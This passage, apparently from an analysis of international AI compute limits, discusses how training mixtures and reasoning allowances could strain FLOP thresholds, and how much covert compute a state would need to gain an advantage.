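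To measure how much these limits add, a laboratory could train several models with the same total compute but different shares of pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, then test them with the same allowance for reasoning. If the best mixture performed like an ordinary model with twice the compute, a limit with a tenfold safety margin would still work. If it performed like one with twenty times the compute, the parties would need separate budgets or tests of the model itself. Erben and colleagues consider such experiments too expensive for outsiders and ask whether enforcement authorities could fund a few targeted ones. Developers of reasoning models already have much of the data, but when the study appeared, only DeepSeek had published details of its methods and use of compute.

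How much Cankaya's objection matters for a compute limit depends on how much covert training, reinforcement learning or inference would give a state a real advantage. Cankaya asks readers this question but offers no estimate. If 10²² FLOPs were enough, 16 hidden H100s could do the work in less than three weeks, and no practical register of chips would reliably prevent it. If it took 10²⁵ FLOPs, the state would have to hide thousands of chips for months.
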